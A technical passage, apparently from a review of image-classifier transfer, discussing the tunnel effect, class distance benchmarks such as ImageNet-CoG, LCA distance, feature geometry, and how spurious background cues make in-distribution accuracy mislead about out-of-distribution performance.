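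One result from the study compares classes while keeping the source of the images the same, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both drawn from the Tiny Images dataset. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a high temperature made CIFAR-100 images easier to detect as foreign, raising the AUROC of one detector from 0.78 to 0.88. Compression thus changed how the features of familiar and unfamiliar classes differed.

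### A common labelling rule

Even if the features separate the classes, an unchanged classifier can only succeed if the labels mean the same thing in both datasets. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound with one term for differences between the images and another for conflict between the labels. For any classifier h in a set H of possible classifiers,

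ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ.

The terms are:

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target.
- d(D_S, D_T) is the divergence between the source and target images. Take any two classifiers in H and find how often they disagree on each dataset. The divergence is twice the largest possible difference between these two rates. It ignores the labels, and half of it lies between 0 and 1.
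- λ is the joint error, the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H can achieve.

Estimating the divergence from m unlabelled images of each dataset adds another term, which shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the smallest joint error. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound. Ben-David and colleagues state it for two classes, but these steps work for any number of classes.

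If the source and target contain the same photographs of cats and dogs, but the target has the two labels swapped, the divergence is zero. Yet every classifier that is right about an image in one dataset is wrong about it in the other, so λ = 1. For CIFAR-10 and STL-10 without monkeys, λ should be small, because both datasets label cats as cats. This holds however different the photographs look, as long as some classifier in H can recognise both kinds. If the monkeys stay in, λ is at least 0.1, because they make up a tenth of the STL-10 images and CIFAR-10 has no label for them.

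CINIC-10 gives a rough idea of the joint error, λ, for CIFAR-10 and shrunken ImageNet photographs. Darlow and colleagues trained a ResNeXt network on the mixture, and it mislabelled 8.55% of the mixed test images, two-ninths of which come from CIFAR-10. If its error rate was the same on both parts, λ is at most about 0.17 for this type of network. Even if every error fell on a CIFAR-10 image, λ would be below 0.39. A smaller network, MobileNet, mislabelled 18%, so the joint error depends on the classifier as well as the labels.

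Datasets that share class names may still label images by different rules. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) describes "category or label bias", in which annotators give similar images different names or use one name for visually different things. For example, CINIC-10's deer class includes cows and goats. Such labels increase λ.

The divergence may be large even when the classes match. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If its error rate is e on equal numbers of each, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), so a classifier that is right on 90% of images gives a value of 1.6. The divergence in the bound is at least as large if H also contains a classifier that always gives the same answer. With a source error of 5% and λ = 0.1, the bound allows a target error of up to 95%.

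CIFAR-10 networks do far better on STL-10 than the bound guarantees. A shared labelling rule makes good transfer possible, but the bound doesn't explain why ordinary training achieves it. Probes trained on the new dataset learn their labels from it, so the shared rule has little bearing on them and cannot by itself explain why their accuracy fell so little on STL-10.

### A common photographic origin

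Photographs from similar sources may share their backgrounds as well as their objects. Suppose that 95% of the ships in a training set are on water and 95% of the trucks are on roads, and that a classifier uses only the background. It scores 95% on new images from that source. If both proportions are 90% in another dataset, it scores 90% there, which looks like good generalisation even though the classifier cannot recognise a ship. Such spurious features lower accuracy on a new dataset only when the pairing of object and background changes.

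CIFAR-10 and STL-10 may well share such pairings, since both come from photographs that people put on the web. Torralba and Efros (2011) note in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that people tend to photograph an object in similar ways, and that this habit may be similar across datasets.

Their experiments nevertheless showed large differences between datasets. They trained a linear classifier to identify which dataset an image came from, using 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, including Tiny Images and ImageNet. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Pictures of a single class also differed between datasets. For cars cropped from images in five datasets, the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 showed cars mostly from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

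Torralba and Efros also trained classifiers to find images containing cars and tested them on other datasets. They measured average precision, which is high when images with cars rank above images without them. These classifiers used hand-designed features, before deep networks became standard, but the experiment is useful because the class stays the same across datasets.

| Test set | Classifier trained on ImageNet | Classifier trained on the test set's own source |
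|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 52.3 | 96.9 |
| MSRC | 42.7 | 68.4 |
| PASCAL | 36.0 | 35.2 |
| LabelMe | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| SUN09 | 11.4 | 28.2 |

Sharing a class was not enough for good transfer. Across all six datasets, average precision fell from 53.4 when classifiers were tested on their own dataset to 27.5 when they were tested on the others. The table also does not clearly show that similar composition helps. The ImageNet classifier scored highest on Caltech-101 and MSRC, which could be because they focus on single objects as ImageNet does, but those two datasets are also easy. Relative to classifiers trained on each dataset's own images, the ImageNet classifier did best on PASCAL and LabelMe.

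Much larger datasets are still easy for a network to tell apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) used three collections of web images (YFCC, CC and DataComp). A modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 45.4% for 20 human volunteers and 33.3% for guessing. The network's accuracy was still 68.4% when the images were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images. When Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection, accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

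Researchers disagree about which differences the networks use. Liu and He found that accuracy stayed high after they added noise or blur, and concluded that the networks use more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that noise and blur don't remove traces of resizing. They gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and each network assigned 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. Networks trained only on the distortions left by resizing scored 88 to 89%, higher than networks trained on the photographs.

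To remove such traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by features from a pretrained network, without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the three collections with only 47% accuracy, from which the researchers conclude that the differences in content are small. This method can miss real differences because it groups images by the strongest variation in their features, which may be between people and landscapes rather than between collections.

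*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) gives evidence that content differs too. A classifier given only a computer-written sentence about each image identified the source collection for 63.8% of images, and one given only object outlines did so for 73.2%. A sentence is unlikely to carry many traces of resizing, so the collections probably differ in both content and processing.

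Common origin could still explain good transfer, because datasets can be told apart by differences that don't affect the classes and so don't matter for transfer. For example, a trace of resizing can reveal where every image came from without making a cat harder to recognise, and two collections can differ in many ways while both show ships on water.

Another experiment by Liu and He suggests that where images come from affects transfer even without classes. They trained self-supervised networks to match altered copies of the same image, then measured the loss on other collections. DataComp and LAION both take their images from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. A network trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.801 on LAION, close to the 1.779 of a network trained on LAION itself. On YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the DataComp network's loss was 2.216, compared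 with 1.761 for a network trained on YFCC. The networks had no class labels, so a shared labelling rule cannot explain why transfer was easier between the two Common Crawl collections. Similar filtering of these two collections may also have contributed.

### Which results separate the explanations

All three explanations predict good transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, so that result cannot distinguish between them. The ten CIFAR-100 classes are more informative because their images come from the same source as CIFAR-10's, yet probes on them lost accuracy in the tunnel. A common source is therefore not enough to preserve the late features. The experiment in which Hui and colleagues trained on two groups and then used finer labels suggests the same. For frozen features, selective compression is the best-supported explanation, although nobody has yet shown that stronger compression does not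 harm the shared classes.

An unchanged classifier needs features that separate the classes and labels that keep their meaning, and it may also benefit from familiar backgrounds. The car experiments show that accuracy can still drop a lot when the datasets share a label. The results above don't show how much of a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on STL-10 comes from the objects and how much from their surroundings.

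To test whether CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share background cues that a classifier can use, one could cover the object in every image, train a classifier on the CIFAR-10 backgrounds and test it on the STL-10 backgrounds. With nine shared classes, guessing gives 11%, so a much higher score would show that the datasets share such cues, though not that an ordinary network relies on them. To test that, one could paste STL-10 objects onto backgrounds from other classes and measure how far the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network falls. Pasting the same objects onto different backgrounds from their own class would control for the damage done by cutting and pasting.

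## What happens to transfer as the classes diverge?

Harun and colleagues trained most of their networks on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. These include tabby cats and 19 breeds of dog, while CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both have the classes "cat" and "dog". Harun and colleagues report that no ImageNet-100 class overlaps with those of CIFAR-10 or STL-10, which is true only if a narrow class, such as a breed of dog, doesn't count as overlapping with the broader class that contains it.

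### What counts as overlap

Two datasets can share a label, or one can have a broader version of the other's label. Two classes can also look alike without either containing the other.

| Relation | Class in ImageNet-100 | Class in the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | pickup | pickup truck (CIFAR-100) |
| Child and parent | tabby | cat (CIFAR-10, STL-10) |
| Similar appearance only | coyote | dog (CIFAR-10, STL-10) |

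Transfer between a parent class and its child classes depends on which of them the classifier was trained on. The results on STL-10 and Oxford Pets suggested that learning dog breeds helps a classifier recognise dogs more than learning the general class "dog" helps it tell breeds apart.

The claim of no overlap holds for STL-10 if only identical labels count. But at least four of STL-10's ten classes have subclasses in ImageNet-100, such as robins for birds and langurs for monkeys. For some of the other test datasets, the claim fails even for identical labels. CIFAR-100 shares pickup trucks with ImageNet-100, and Oxford Pets shares boxers and Chihuahuas. Harun and colleagues acknowledge matching labels only for ImageNet-R, which shares 19 classes with ImageNet-100 but shows them as paintings, toys and other renditions.

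### Training on more varied data

Harun and colleagues tested whether the tunnel, the late layers where probes on new datasets lose accuracy, occurs outside small networks trained on CIFAR. They trained 64 networks, 52 on ImageNet-100, eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10, using eight designs from three families (VGG, ResNet and vision transformers). They then used 8,604 linear probes to test every layer of each network on its own training classes and on eight out-of-distribution datasets.

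They then compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. The table gives the average percentage of the best layer's OOD accuracy that the penultimate layer retained. It also gives the ID/OOD alignment score, which is high only if a network does well on both old and new classes.

| Change | Performance retained | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips | 64% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.25 |
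| Training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 36% → 73% | 0.12 → 0.22 |
| Increasing a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers | 89% → 69% | 0.28 → 0.25 |
| Shrinking the image less in the early layers | 65% → 84% | 0.18 → 0.26 |

The extra depth mainly made the last layers a worse place to probe. Alignment fell only slightly.

Larger training images usually helped convolutional networks. Without augmentation, a ResNet-18 retained 41% of its best OOD accuracy when trained on 32-pixel images and 81% when trained on 224-pixel images. A small vision transformer retained less with larger images, 95% at 32 pixels and 64% at 224, although its average OOD accuracy was 32% at both sizes. With augmentation, the transformer retained more than 93% at either size, and larger images raised its accuracy from 33% to 46%.

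Harun and colleagues ranked the influences by fitting a regression model to all 512 combinations of network and OOD dataset, then applying SHAP, which divides each prediction among the variables behind it. The number of training classes had the largest positive effect on the percentage retained, and image size had the largest on alignment. Augmentation came second for both. The choice between a convolutional network and a transformer mattered least.

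The number of parameters per training image played only a minor role in this ranking. A ResNet-34 retained 63%, while an 11-layer VGG with fewer than half as many parameters per image retained 87%. This apparent exception cannot isolate the effect of parameters, because the networks also differ in depth, skip connections and the size of their first filters.

### More classes, or closer classes?

To separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images, Harun and colleagues trained an 11-layer VGG on 10,000 ImageNet images in every run, split into 10 classes of 1,000 images, 50 of 200, or 100 of 100. The tunnel became much weaker as the number of classes grew, even though the network saw fewer images of each class. In a second experiment with 100 classes, going from 200 to 700 images per class had only a small effect on the percentage retained and a medium effect on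 alignment.

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 supports the same conclusion. Both training sets have 50,000 images of the same size from the same source, yet the networks trained on 100 classes retained about twice as much.

However, adding classes also makes it more likely that some training class resembles a class in the test dataset. For example, CIFAR-100 includes several kinds of flower, and one of the eight test datasets consists entirely of flowers. Similarly, going from 10 to 100 ImageNet classes could add a dog breed or a bird that helps with the pet and bird datasets. These experiments show that more classes help when the number of images is fixed, but not how much of the benefit comes from this resemblance.

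### How common is the tunnel?

Harun and colleagues grouped their 64 networks by the average percentage of OOD performance each retained. They call the tunnel strong in the 39 networks that retained less than 80%, medium in the 13 that retained 80 to 90%, and weak in the eight that retained 90 to 95%. The other four retained at least 95%, and they count these as having practically no tunnel.

Two of those four were small transformers trained on 32-pixel images, and their average OOD accuracy was only 32 to 33%.

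They also probed eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes. Six retained more than 95% on average. The other two were versions of ResNet-50, one trained with labels from the start (82%) and one that first learned without labels (86%). The version trained with labels from the start retained 99.8% on STL-10 but only 37% on 100 variants of aircraft, where a probe on the penultimate layer scored 17% and one on the best layer must have scored about 46%. All eight retained at least 99.6% on STL-10, so testing on STL-10 alone would not have revealed the losses on other datasets.

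These results limit what one can conclude from CIFAR-10. The original tunnel experiments used small images and mostly 10 or 100 classes, and Harun and colleagues found a tunnel in every network they trained on CIFAR. They therefore revised the hypothesis to say that the tunnel starts later as the training data become more diverse, and disappears when the data are diverse enough. They write that the starting layer is "proportional" to diversity, but they did not measure diversity as a single quantity, so this is best read as a general trend rather than a formula. In practice, the penultimate layer is often a poor place to probe a CIFAR-10 network on new classes, but usually a good place to probe a modern ImageNet network.

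### Five levels of distance

The eight OOD datasets differ in image style, number of classes and label granularity, so they cannot isolate the effect of distance between classes. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ImageNet-CoG benchmark to measure that effect. Its new classes come from ImageNet-21K, the full collection of about 14 million images in 21,841 classes. The usual 1,000 training classes come from the same collection, so the kind of photograph and the labelling process stay nearly the same.

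They measured distance with WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings compiled by linguists, in which tiger cats come under cats and everything comes under "entity". Let p(c) be the share of all concepts in the hierarchy that fall under c. The information content of c is

IC(c) = −log p(c),

which is zero for "entity" and large for a narrow class. If a is the lowest common ancestor of two classes c₁ and c₂, their Lin similarity is

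sim(c₁, c₂) = 2 · IC(a) / (IC(c₁) + IC(c₂)).

Suppose the hierarchy has 20,000 concepts, of which 20 are felines and 4,000 are animals. A class with nothing below it has an information content of log 20,000 ≈ 9.9, while "feline" has 6.9 and "animal" has 1.6. Two classes with nothing below them have a similarity of 6.9/9.9 ≈ 0.70 if their closest shared ancestor is "feline", 0.16 if it is "animal" and zero if it is "entity".

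The similarity of a new class to the whole training set is its similarity to the nearest training class:

S(c) = max over training classes t of sim(c, t).

Adding training classes can raise this value but never lower it, so the class-count experiments above also changed the distance to the test classes.

Before ranking the classes, Sariyildiz and colleagues removed every ancestor of a training class. They removed "cat", for example, because "tiger cat" is one of the 1,000 training classes. Under this rule, the cats and dogs of STL-10 would not count as new to a network trained on ImageNet-100. A narrower class under a training class could still qualify. They also removed classes with fewer than 782 images, everything under "person", and 70 classes that they judged offensive or ambiguous. From the remaining 5,146 classes, they formed five levels of 1,000 classes each, from the most similar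 to the training classes (L1) to the least (L5). Each level has about 1.1 million training images, close to ImageNet's 1.28 million.

They then froze 31 published networks and fitted a target-trained probe for each level. Every network became less accurate at each step from L1 to L5.

This fall might instead occur because the classes in L5 are harder for any network to tell apart. To check, Sariyildiz and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 separately on each level and compared it with a probe on the frozen features. The probe fell further behind the fine-tuned network as distance increased, so the frozen features did become less suitable. However, the fine-tuned networks started from ImageNet weights, which may have helped them less on distant classes. If so, this comparison understates the effect of distance.

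The result depends somewhat on how one measures distance. Sariyildiz and colleagues re-sorted the same 5,000 classes by the similarity of their written descriptions, measured with a language model trained on Wikipedia. The far levels were then easier than under WordNet, and accuracy fell less steeply. WordNet distance therefore seems to track how difficult the classes are for the networks better than the description-based measure does, though neither measure uses the images.

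Objects from "unseen" classes may still have appeared in training, because a photograph labelled with one class can also show an object from another. When Sariyildiz and colleagues applied classifiers for the new classes to ImageNet images, and ImageNet classifiers to images of the new classes, about 2.7% of the images received a prediction with more than 99% confidence. In several of those they inspected, a supposedly new object had arguably appeared in training without its label. They think this is too rare to affect the findings.

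### Which training methods hold up

Several self-supervised versions of ResNet-50 were more accurate than the ordinary supervised version at every level, and their advantage tended to grow with distance. One of them, trained with the DINO method, was among the best of the 31 networks on L5, some of which were much larger.

Other methods improved accuracy on the training classes without helping much on distant ones. MixUp and CutMix, which combine two training images and their labels, raised accuracy on ImageNet but not on the new classes. Small vision transformers clearly beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet but did slightly worse on L5. Distillation, which trains one network to copy another's outputs, helped at every level, but less as the classes grew more distant. Network designs found by automated search, however, kept a stable lead.

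The MixUp result may differ from Harun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps because their crops and flips change only the image, while MixUp also changes the label. Mixing labels may adapt the features more closely to the training classes, although the benchmark doesn't test this directly. Harun and colleagues also found no tunnel in a ConvNeXt and a transformer trained with both MixUp and CutMix. The last layer can therefore have the best features even when a method that helps on the training classes brings no gain on distant ones.

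How networks rank also depends on the number of labelled images. With at most 128 images per class, transformers led ResNet-50 by 3 to 4 percentage points even on L5. They lost that lead only when the probes used all the images. A ranking made with plentiful labels may therefore be wrong for someone who has only a few.

### How far off the mistakes are

A class hierarchy can also measure how bad a classifier's mistakes are. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, used it in this way on test sets that keep the ImageNet classes but change the images. If the true class is y and the classifier predicts y′, the distance of the mistake is

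D(y′, y) = IC(y) − IC(a),

where a is again their lowest common ancestor. With the numbers from the example above, confusing two kinds of feline costs 9.9 − 6.9 = 3.0, and confusing a feline with a distant animal costs 8.3. A classifier's LCA distance is the average over the ImageNet test images that it gets wrong, so it needs no OOD images.

A classifier's mistakes may indicate which features it uses. One that recognises ostriches by their long necks and legs will tend to confuse them with flamingos or cranes. One that relies on the grass behind them may confuse them with lions. Long legs still help when the ostrich is a drawing, but the grass may be missing.

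Shi and colleagues compared 75 published models. Of these, 36 were trained on ImageNet labels and 39 were vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The table shows R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for, with either ImageNet accuracy or LCA distance as the predictor.

| Test set | ImageNet accuracy | LCA distance |
|---|---|---|
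| ImageNet-V2 (careful copy) | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-A (images a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| ObjectNet (unusual poses and scenes) | 0.27 | 0.92 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 73% on ImageNet, while CLIP RN50, a vision-language model of similar size, scored 58%. But CLIP RN50's mistakes were closer to the true class, with an average distance of 6.33 against 6.54, and it was more accurate on sketches, by 33% to 24%. On ImageNet-V2, the ResNet-50 was still ahead, by 61% to 51%.

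The low correlations for ImageNet accuracy come largely from mixing two model families that follow different lines. Within either family, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on most of these test sets fairly well. LCA distance puts both families on one line, which helps compare them but doesn't explain why they differ. The two families were trained on different images and with different supervision.

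The result also holds without WordNet. Shi and colleagues built a hierarchy from each of the 75 models by clustering the model's average features for each class. With these hierarchies, the average correlation between LCA distance and OOD accuracy was 0.93 on ObjectNet and 0.77 on sketches, somewhat lower than with WordNet.

They also tried using the hierarchy to train a better classifier. They fitted a new head to a frozen ResNet-18, with targets that gave partial credit to related classes, and averaged its weights with those of an ordinary head. Accuracy on renditions was 33.5%, compared with 32.5% when they averaged two ordinary heads, and ImageNet accuracy was almost unchanged. The one-point gain suggests that a better head can recover only a little of the loss.

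LCA distance is of little use for the standard test from CIFAR-10 to STL-10. Shi and colleagues expect it to distinguish models less well when there are few classes, since ten classes allow few degrees of mistake. It also did much worse than plain accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the test set most like the original ImageNet.

### Choosing between equally accurate networks

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) asked whether anything about similarly accurate CIFAR-10 networks predicts which will transfer best to new classes. They trained networks of many designs on CIFAR-10 with two optimisers, varying the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. All the networks fitted more than 99% of the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on the test set. They then trained probes on the networks' penultimate-layer features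 of CIFAR-100 and shrunken ImageNet images.

Networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy differed widely on the new classes. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted these differences weakly and inconsistently, as did simple statistics such as how many features are zero. Measures of the shape of each class in feature space predicted them better.

The simplest of these is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of one class's features along perpendicular directions, it is

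PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i².

Ten equal variances give a value of 10. The variances 100, 40, 5, 0.2 and 0.05, which had a numerical rank of 4 in the earlier example, give only about 1.8, because most of the variation lies in one direction. Numerical rank also predicted transfer in most settings, but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 trained with one of the optimisers.

Two other successful measures come from a theory of how easily a linear classifier can separate classes. Take the features of P classes and project them onto a random subspace. Let N be the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain separable at least half the time. Then

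N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

Here D is the effective dimension, which resembles the participation ratio but gives more weight to the images that determine where a boundary can go. R is the spread of a class relative to its centre. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and it falls when training shrinks the variation within classes without making them easier to separate.

With P = 2, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, an effective dimension of 10 gives N ≈ 11 and a dimension of 5 gives N ≈ 6, so a lower dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. But the networks with lower effective dimension and utility did worse on new classes, which fits the idea of selective compression. This relationship is a correlation, and it holds only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well. Untrained networks also have a high dimension, but they transfer poorly.

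When Chou and colleagues tested the unmodified networks on damaged CIFAR-10 images, CIFAR-10 accuracy was the best predictor, though not for every kind of damage, and the geometric pattern did not carry over. The narrow range of CIFAR-10 accuracies therefore can't fully explain why accuracy failed to predict transfer to new classes. But this test differed from those on new classes in its head as well as its classes, since it alone used the original head. Training a probe on the damaged images would help show which difference matters.

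### A test on published weights

Chou and colleagues also applied their measures to 20 ImageNet designs for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that the set with the higher effective dimension and utility would transfer better to nine other datasets, including pets, cars, textures and skin lesions, and made no prediction where the two measures were inconclusive.

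The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy, but much of the gap comes from the older weights usually being better. The 126 comparisons cover 14 designs, and the measures favoured the older weights in 13 of them. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The measures' whole advantage over this rule came from one design, a wide ResNet, where they correctly favoured the newer weights. They were right in only one of nine comparisons on the largest vision transformer.

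The test shows that higher ImageNet accuracy can accompany worse transfer. For one small RegNet, a convolutional design, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered probe accuracy on aircraft from 40% to 23%. The test gives weaker evidence that a user can choose weights using the geometric measures.

### What each design holds fixed

The four studies change different things, so their results answer different questions.

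| Study | Held fixed | Varied on purpose | Changed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harun and colleagues | the probing method and most test datasets | training classes, image size, augmentation, network design | distance from training to test classes |
| Sariyildiz and colleagues | source of images, number of classes | distance of the new classes | possibly the difficulty of the classes |
| Shi and colleagues | the classes | kind of image, family of model | the models' training data |
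| Chou and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 | training images and, roughly, ID accuracy | network design and training settings | shape of the features |

Only ImageNet-CoG varies the distance between classes while keeping the source of the images fixed. It is therefore the best evidence that transfer gets worse as classes diverge. However, its networks were trained on 1,000 classes, so it cannot show how steeply transfer would fall for a network trained on ten.

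None of these studies separated the effect of the number of training classes from the effect of their distance to the new ones. One could do so by training two networks on 100 classes each, with the same number of images, and testing both on the animals and vehicles in STL-10. One training set would include many animals but no vehicles, and the other many vehicles but no animals. If only the number of classes matters, the two networks should do about equally well on each group. If distance matters, each network should do better than the other on the group closer to its training classes.

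## Why does this success not predict success under larger shifts?

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature, such as the water behind ships, can do well on a same-class test set where ships are also usually on water. Relying more on the background can even raise its accuracy there, so a high score does not rule out failure on other datasets.

### One cue, three datasets

Suppose a classifier must tell ships from trucks. It goes by the background on a fraction m of the images and by the object on the rest, where it is right 80% of the time. If the background points to the correct class on a fraction q of the images, accuracy is

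acc = 0.8(1 − m) + qm = 0.8 + (q − 0.8)m.

Relying more on the background helps when q is above 0.8 and hurts when it is below. Suppose q is 0.95 in the training source, 0.93 in a same-class test set, and 0.3 in a "reversed" dataset, which has many ships in dry dock and many trucks on ferries. The last column of the table shows a mixture of 90% images like those in the same-class test set and 10% like those in the reversed dataset.

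| Reliance on background, m | Training source | Same-class test set | Reversed dataset | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.2 | 83.0% | 82.6% | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 86.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |
| 0.8 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 40.0% | 85.4% |

Across the four classifiers, accuracy on the same-class test set rises linearly with accuracy on the training source, by 0.87 points for each extra point. On the reversed dataset, accuracy falls by 3.3 points for each extra point on the training source.

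In the mixture, average accuracy still rises with m, although the classifier with m = 0.8 gets most of the reversed images wrong. The average cue reliability is 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.867, which is above 0.8. Greater reliance on the background would lower average accuracy only if reversed images made up more than about 20% of the mixture.

A rising line can appear even on the reversed dataset if the classifiers differ in how well they recognise objects. If m is fixed at 0.5 and accuracy on the object ranges from 60% to 90%, overall accuracy ranges from 77.5% to 92.5% on the training source and from 45% to 60% on the reversed dataset. The classifiers all lie on one line, 32.5 points below their original accuracy, so none has any effective robustness relative to the others. A strong correlation therefore doesn't show that the cue is harmless, because the classifiers may just depend on it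 to the same degree.

### Why training picks up the cue

In the example, the background is more reliable than the object during training, so using the background helps a classifier minimise its training errors. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers also use cues like the background when the object alone is enough to determine the label.

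In one experiment, handwritten digits were split into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and enough features were computed from each digit for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly. A two-valued feature representing background colour was then added. In training, the colour agreed with the class on between 50% and 100% of the images. In testing, it always matched the wrong class. The more often colour and class had agreed in training, the lower the accuracy on the test images, even though the classifier never needed the colour.

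Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two kinds of imbalance in the training data. The first is geometric skew. If the background separates most of the images, the classifier needs the object features only for the exceptions, and fitting a few exceptions takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. Training methods that favour small weights therefore produce classifiers that rely partly on the background.

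Statistical skew concerns training time, and a model with two features is enough to show it. Let the class y be +1 or −1, let the object feature equal y, and let the background feature equal y on a share p of the images and −y on the rest. A linear classifier with weight w₁ on the object and w₂ on the background has an average exponential loss of

L = e^(−w₁) · [p e^(−w₂) + (1 − p) e^(w₂)].

Whatever w₁ is, the best w₂ is ½ log(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.47 when p = 0.95. Gradient descent moves w₂ towards this value. It also increases w₁ without limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the training time, so the background's relative influence shrinks to nothing extremely slowly. If a ship has the wrong background and is partly hidden, so that its object feature has a quarter of the usual strength, the classifier mislabels it until w₁ exceeds 4 × 1.47 ≈ 5.9.

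The team also showed that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present. They found effects of both skews in ResNets and fully connected networks, but their proofs do not cover these networks.

### When better means worse

If some classifiers rely on a cue more than others, those that are more accurate on the training source may be less accurate elsewhere. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset on which accuracy at a new hospital had varied widely. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained only the last layer of each on data from the source hospitals. They did this for one to ten passes, with ten retraining seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

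For nearly all the networks, classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the team also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of a group to use different features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, and their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

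Teney and colleagues explain such patterns with a linear model that has robust and spurious features, and a simplified version shows where the turning point comes from. Suppose a model estimates a quantity from two noisy measurements, giving weight w to the spurious one and 1 − w to the robust one. The robust measurement always has noise of variance 1. The spurious one has variance v, which is 0.25 in-distribution and 4 out-of-distribution. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the expected squared error is

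(1 − w)² + v w².

| Weight on spurious measurement, w | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Up to w = 0.2, both errors fall, because even a poor second measurement helps a little. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the ID error keeps falling while the OOD error more than triples. Anyone who chooses the model with the lowest ID error will choose w = 0.8.

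An earlier large study by Wenzel and others had found no such trade-off on any dataset. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. When they pooled their ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the inverse pattern disappeared. The remaining models had similar ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy, forming the same vertical band that Wenzel's group had reported for this dataset.

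They found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, in which photographed birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They also cite Kaplun and others, who had earlier found a group of CIFAR images, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which classifiers with higher ID accuracy do worse. So even within the standard benchmark of this kind, a good average can hide images that follow the opposite trend.

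### Searching for hidden failures

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such images systematically. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the design, pretraining and settings, and recorded which OOD images each model got right. They then used their method, OODSelect, to search for a subset of a given size S on which ID and OOD accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible.

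Let Z_ij be 1 if model i is right about image j and 0 if it is wrong, and give every image a selection weight s_j between 0 and 1. Model i's accuracy on the selected images is

acc_s(i) = Σ_j s_j Z_ij / Σ_j s_j.

OODSelect chooses the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(Φ⁻¹(acc_ID), Φ⁻¹(acc_s)) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)².

The first term is the correlation across models on the probit scale used for accuracy on the line. The second keeps the subset's size close to S. The search changes which images count towards OOD accuracy, but not the models or their ID accuracies.

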